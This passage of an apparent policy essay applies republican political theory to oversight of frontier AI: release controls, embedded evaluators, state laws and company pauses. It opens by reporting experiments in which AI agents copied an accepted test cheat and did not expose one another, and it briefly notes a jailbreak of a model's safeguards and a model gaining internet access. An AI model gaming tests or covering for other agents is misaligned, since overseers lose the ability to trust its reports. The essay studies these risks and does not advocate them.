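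These results are a serious warning for anyone who plans to use many copies of one system as checks on one another. They show much less about systems built to be different. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and nearly all the agents were teammates on the same task, with no reason to expose one another. When Vaid showed other models a cheat that had been accepted, the rest of the OpenAI models and two open models from other developers also cheated more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So another developer's model may refuse to cheat where the first model cheats, but nobody can assume that it will. In an earlier study that Vaid cites, a previous Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

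The experiments also used programming problems with one obvious way to cheat, a task very different from governing. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread among agents, but notes that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat. So far there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others.

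A better design would give the checking system its own training, its own sources and no access to the workers' shared record. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a similar plan by the research organisation Transluce to train a separate AI on many experiments on another model. People could then ask this assistant, for instance, whether the other model has an objective it would not disclose. The assistant would also turn the question into a test and produce the data, so that people could rerun the test themselves instead of having to trust its answer.

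A republican could still object even if rival systems checked one another perfectly. By forcing one another to track people's interests, the systems might pass Pettit's 1997 test. They would fail his later one if people had no say in what the systems checked for and could not settle a disagreement between the systems. The farmers would need a court that could understand at least one of the systems well enough to use it against the others.

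### Whether the framework decides the result in advance

A critic could say that Rost's test is unfair. He takes his requirements from theories that value reasons people can follow and power they can contest, then applies them to a machine that he defines as beyond human understanding, so the machine could hardly have passed.

Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, whereas a rigged test would have failed them all. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, and COMPAS does badly on legitimacy. He adds that each failure may reveal a limit of the theory as well as a fault in the machine, and that classifying the failures is more useful than a general feeling that rule by machines would be bad.

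The first reply shows that the framework can distinguish one human institution from another, but not that a superintelligence could ever satisfy it. The critic also has a stronger objection than the one Rost answers. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer judge an agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so those checks fail under a radical gap by definition.

Whether a particular system doing a particular job has passed that point remains an open question. The answer depends on the system's intelligence, but also on the task, what the system must disclose and who is watching. The river's overseers might be able to judge the system's monthly forecasts long after they had lost track of its plans for the next decade. A regulator with three engineers might be unable to judge a system that a regulator with three hundred still could.

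## Oversight of the companies that build frontier AI

People still control the strongest AI systems, and most of those people work for a few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide what to train, when to release it and who may use it first. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic let a handful of partners use Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The partners could repair their own systems early, while everyone else had to wait. Anthropic alone chose the partners, though it may have chosen them sensibly.

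In *Artificial Sovereigns*, the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman argues that this kind of power is a constitutional problem, because technology companies hold state-like powers without the checks that a constitution places on a state. He wrote soon after the news that Cambridge Analytica had mined Facebook profiles, so his examples are companies like Facebook and Amazon. He proposes making their power contestable, which need not mean abolishing it. He says American reformers did this before, when industrial companies gained a similar hold over economic and political life, by using antitrust law, public utilities, regulatory agencies and a mass labour movement.

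Rahman wants regulators to give the public a voice in what technology companies do. He would also limit the companies, for instance by stopping Amazon from selling its own goods on the marketplace it runs, and use competition to restrain them.

The idea of separating functions applies easily to AI, since a company that profits from releasing a model should not be the only judge of whether it is safe. Competition works less well as a check, because a rival model gives customers an alternative but also gives each company a reason to cut its safety tests short. Competition also doesn't protect a hospital whose records a criminal steals with the help of a model the hospital never used. Rahman accepts that controlling such power will sometimes mean giving up a technology altogether.

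He does not use Pettit's three conditions, and neither do the officials, companies and critics in the disputes of 2026. Judging AI oversight by those conditions therefore extends Pettit's theory, and another republican theorist might reach different verdicts.

### Federal control of model releases

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, Donald Trump told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government up to thirty days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. By its terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licences or create any right enforceable in court.

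Ten days later the government forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. The company had released them on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he barred the company from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no basis for the restrictions. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5.21pm. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so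 it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same weaknesses and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence for outsiders to weigh it against. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

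On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department may reimpose the controls.

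According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the directive's probable legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one this broadly.

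A private order to one company is close to the opposite of a general, public law. Gowder also judges discretion by how much harm a power can do and how easily one official can use it, and this power does very badly by that standard. Lutnick needed only one letter to withdraw a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI's experience comes close to domination without interference. On 26 June the company released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Officials had asked for this but had not ordered it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news", and the company had to wait until July for permission to release the model widely. The request was hard to refuse because the government had just shut down a rival's best product.

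Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work on shared priorities and a significant amount of computing power. These may all be useful, and some extended work already under way. But a company also has reason to be generous to officials whose permission it depends on.

The administration then extended its control to early access, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. In August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

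Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. He imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but non-manipulability concerns what officials are able to do, and neither abuse would be easy to detect under an unpublished framework.

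Secrecy also harms honest officials. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. If the government had published its reasons, people could have checked them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

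Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited outsiders to examine their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access much like an employee's. It argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

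Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The evaluators are there by agreement, so either company could end the arrangement by withdrawing consent or declining to renew.

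METR's recent reviews show how much these terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but the reviewers had seen little beyond the company's internal risk report.

Redactions mattered little in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which described an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A company has more reason to redact when the evaluator has seen something worth hiding. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR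 could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence.

Even so, readers learned something that Anthropic had not told them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, where it put the figure just below 2 and acknowledged that the true one might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

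SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR also discloses that it shares a building with employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have close friends among them. Accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR previously stated in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight.

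Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave. An evaluator at an AI company is more like an ombudsman who can publish a report but cannot make anyone act on it. Gyges is right about that. Gyges's further suggestion that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight is harder to accept, because METR used its access to publish a finding less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own account.

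METR's presence in both companies creates a different risk, because any blind spot in its tests will affect the reports on both. A public body that appointed several evaluators and assigned them to companies at random would reduce this risk and stop companies from choosing reviewers they expect to be lenient.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have put some duties into statute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from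 2028, which no state law has done before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Anyone can read these laws. They apply to every company that fits a description, and companies get notice well before their duties begin. In form, any of these laws is far better than a private letter from the commerce secretary.

However, the companies decide much of what the laws require of them. California's law lists topics that a framework must cover, but each developer decides how much risk it will accept, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 1 million dollars, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. The same proportion of a 50,000-dollar salary would be less than 100 dollars.

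Incident reports leave the state dependent on the company for its facts, and the same kind of dependence defeated Australia's ombudsman in the Robodebt case. Employees who can safely contradict their employer provide a second source, and Illinois's auditors should provide another. The auditors' reliability will depend on who picks them, who pays them and what they may see. A developer that could replace its auditor every year would soon settle on a lenient one.

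### Pauses and promises

The companies have also restrained themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

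These decisions may have made people safer, and a company makes a sacrifice when it lets its competitors catch up. But whoever can order a pause can also end it, so the public is in the position of the employee whose boss could fire her for her opinions but has not done so.

A written promise is a little better than a pause, because outsiders can notice when a company breaks it. Putting the promise in the framework that California requires is better still, because the state's attorney general can then seek a penalty if the company breaks it. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish and explain the change.

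### Judging the four arrangements

| Arrangement | Empire of law | Dispersion of power | Counter-majoritarian condition | Contestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal release controls | Fails: unpublished framework and private orders to single companies | Mostly fails: the executive branch imposes and lifts restrictions | Mostly fails: a president can change the policy alone | Weak: a company can negotiate or sue, but may get no reasons to challenge |
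| Embedded evaluators | Weak: each company sets the terms | Partly met: a second source of facts with no power to act | Fails: the company can end access | Weak: reports help critics but bind nobody |
| State laws | Mostly met: public, general and prospective, but companies write the frameworks | Partly met: several states can enforce, but they rely on companies for most facts | Fails: ordinary legislation can repeal or override them | Partly met: attorneys general can go to court, but most people cannot |
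| Companies' pauses and rules | Weak: companies write and interpret their own rules | Fails: one company makes and judges each decision | Fails: the company can change its mind | Fails: no outside body can reverse a decision |

The June order involves the Treasury, the National Security Agency, Homeland Security and Commerce, but this doesn't earn the federal government a better mark for dispersion, because the heads of all four answer to the president. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's own AI testing centre tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones after the withdrawal, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But those researchers are a weak check on the head of Commerce, who had withdrawn the model, because they work in his department.

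Congress and the courts are more independent, but they have done less. Six days after the withdrawal, the Office of Rep. Liccardo questioned this new use of export controls in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Just Security had predicted that the courts would quickly frustrate any permit system without a basis in statute. But judges have to wait for someone to bring a case, and a company losing customers every day may prefer to negotiate.

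The evaluators' partial mark for dispersion is also debatable, because they lack the power to stop anything, which a check usually has. They earn it because they can alert everyone at once, like the courts in Gowder's account. METR's finding about the early-warning threshold could restrain Anthropic in this way if a legislator, regulator or large customer is willing to act on it.

All four arrangements do badly on the counter-majoritarian condition, but this matters less because Pettit meant the condition for basic laws. A rule about testing AI models may be out of date in two years, and entrenching it would make its mistakes harder to fix. A right to reasons and a prompt hearing deserves stronger protection, because people need it to get other rules corrected. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights, the learned numbers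 that make up a model, should come with the protections of free speech law, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

The state laws are also vulnerable to federal override. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* links the June order to one from December 2025 on overriding state AI laws. Congress could override a state's law with an ordinary statute, though a president cannot repeal it by decree.

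The companies are better able to contest decisions than everyone else, which the column on contestation does not show. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks because it had lawyers, engineers and access to officials. A foreign hospital that had been using Fable to check its software had no one to complain to. People who think a company has released a model too soon also have no one to complain to. An attorney general may take up their case, but they cannot require one to do so.

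### Would fewer hands be safer?

Rahman and Pettit assume that concentrated power is a danger to be reduced. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues nearly the opposite. It claims that most people behave well when they are safe and well informed, and that past tyrants did most of their harm out of greed, ignorance or fear of losing power. On this view, someone with a loyal superintelligence would have honest advice, no rivals to fear and wealth without taking it from anyone. The essay therefore predicts that secure power would improve its holder over time, and puts the chance of good or very good results at 90 to 99 per cent.

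Distributing AI widely looks worse on this view. An AI system that can improve itself and invent weapons is more like a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb than an ordinary gun, and giving one to everybody would include the most vicious people. Preventing attacks would then require watching everyone, so power would still be concentrated in whoever did the watching.

The second half of this argument is stronger, and today's rules do little to address it. The federal framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The essay suggests that spreading near-term models widely might help, and its worry is about much more powerful systems. But if such systems arrive, a government that controls only the releases of cooperative American companies will have little control over them.

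The claim that secure power improves people is weaker. Nobody has ever held power of this kind, and the author concedes that the psychological evidence is indirect. The estimate also leaves a 1 to 10 per cent risk of something very bad. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent for any one ruler. A country that had ten such rulers in turn would have a

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40 per cent, chance of getting at least one terrible one, so settling on a single ruler does make it less likely that people will ever meet one. But ten removable rulers can be a smaller danger than one who stays for ever. And even if the single ruler turned out well, everyone would live under a kindly master.

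Republicans can also deny that these are the only choices. Dispersing control over a powerful system differs from giving everyone a copy. Two officers who must both turn a key share control of one missile. In the same way, a country could have very few superintelligent systems and require a company, a regulator and a court to agree before anyone used one for certain purposes. The essay partly supports this, since its author thinks a small cooperative group is probably safer than one person, and much better if a democratic process directs it. The practical difficulty is that the legal division of control fails if one administrator can copy the weights or give the system secret instructions.

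### A state strong enough to be worth capturing

Someone has to enforce that division, and only a state is likely to be strong enough. Bagg calls the resulting problem the dilemma of public and private power. States are uniquely able to challenge entrenched private power, but dominant groups have long kept their position by shaping what states do. If the state is weak, AI companies can grow until they are able to write its laws, but making it stronger also makes it more valuable for those companies, or a president, to seize.

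Bagg thinks that powerful private organisations are indispensable, because without them nobody could organise resistance to a government that abused its power. He is therefore wary of nationalising technological infrastructure, which Rahman is willing to consider. Bagg argues that voters know too little, and powerful groups influence the agenda too much, for elections to deliver the collective control that democratic theorists often assume would make public ownership safe. Elections can still keep any faction from having a secure hold on power. A governing party that owned the leading AI laboratories might be able to use them to strengthen its hold, and its opponents might depend on the same laboratories for their AI systems.

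The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns instead that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for later administrations. It proposes that companies voluntarily share new models with the Commerce Department's testers before release, with no new legislation. The withdrawal of Fable weakens this proposal. Congress had passed no licensing law for AI, and Anthropic was already cooperating with government testers, yet officials were able to use an export statute as a choke point. Without a dedicated law, officials still had this power but no rules about when to use it.

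Companies can also capture the officials who oversee them. Anthropic has offered to place engineers beside government evaluators and to contribute testing tools that officials can use across the industry. The government may need this help, but it would make officials depend on a company they regulate, as Bagg fears. A company could also exploit the system by sending a report like Amazon's to get a rival's product off the market, though Amazon may have acted in good faith.

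A statute could reduce both dangers while still letting the government act. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, and wants the same rules for every frontier developer. Conner would allow a president to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Congress could, for example, let the commerce secretary suspend a model for fourteen days with written reasons, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The government could keep the test questions secret, as many examiners do, but publish the standard for passing.

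This might take too long in a real emergency, and judges would need technical advisers who worked for neither the company nor the department. It would also protect companies from officials much better than it protected the public from companies. To do both, the law would have to let someone else start a case. For example, a state attorney general or an evaluator could start one if they thought a model was too dangerous to release and the government was too friendly with its maker to stop it.
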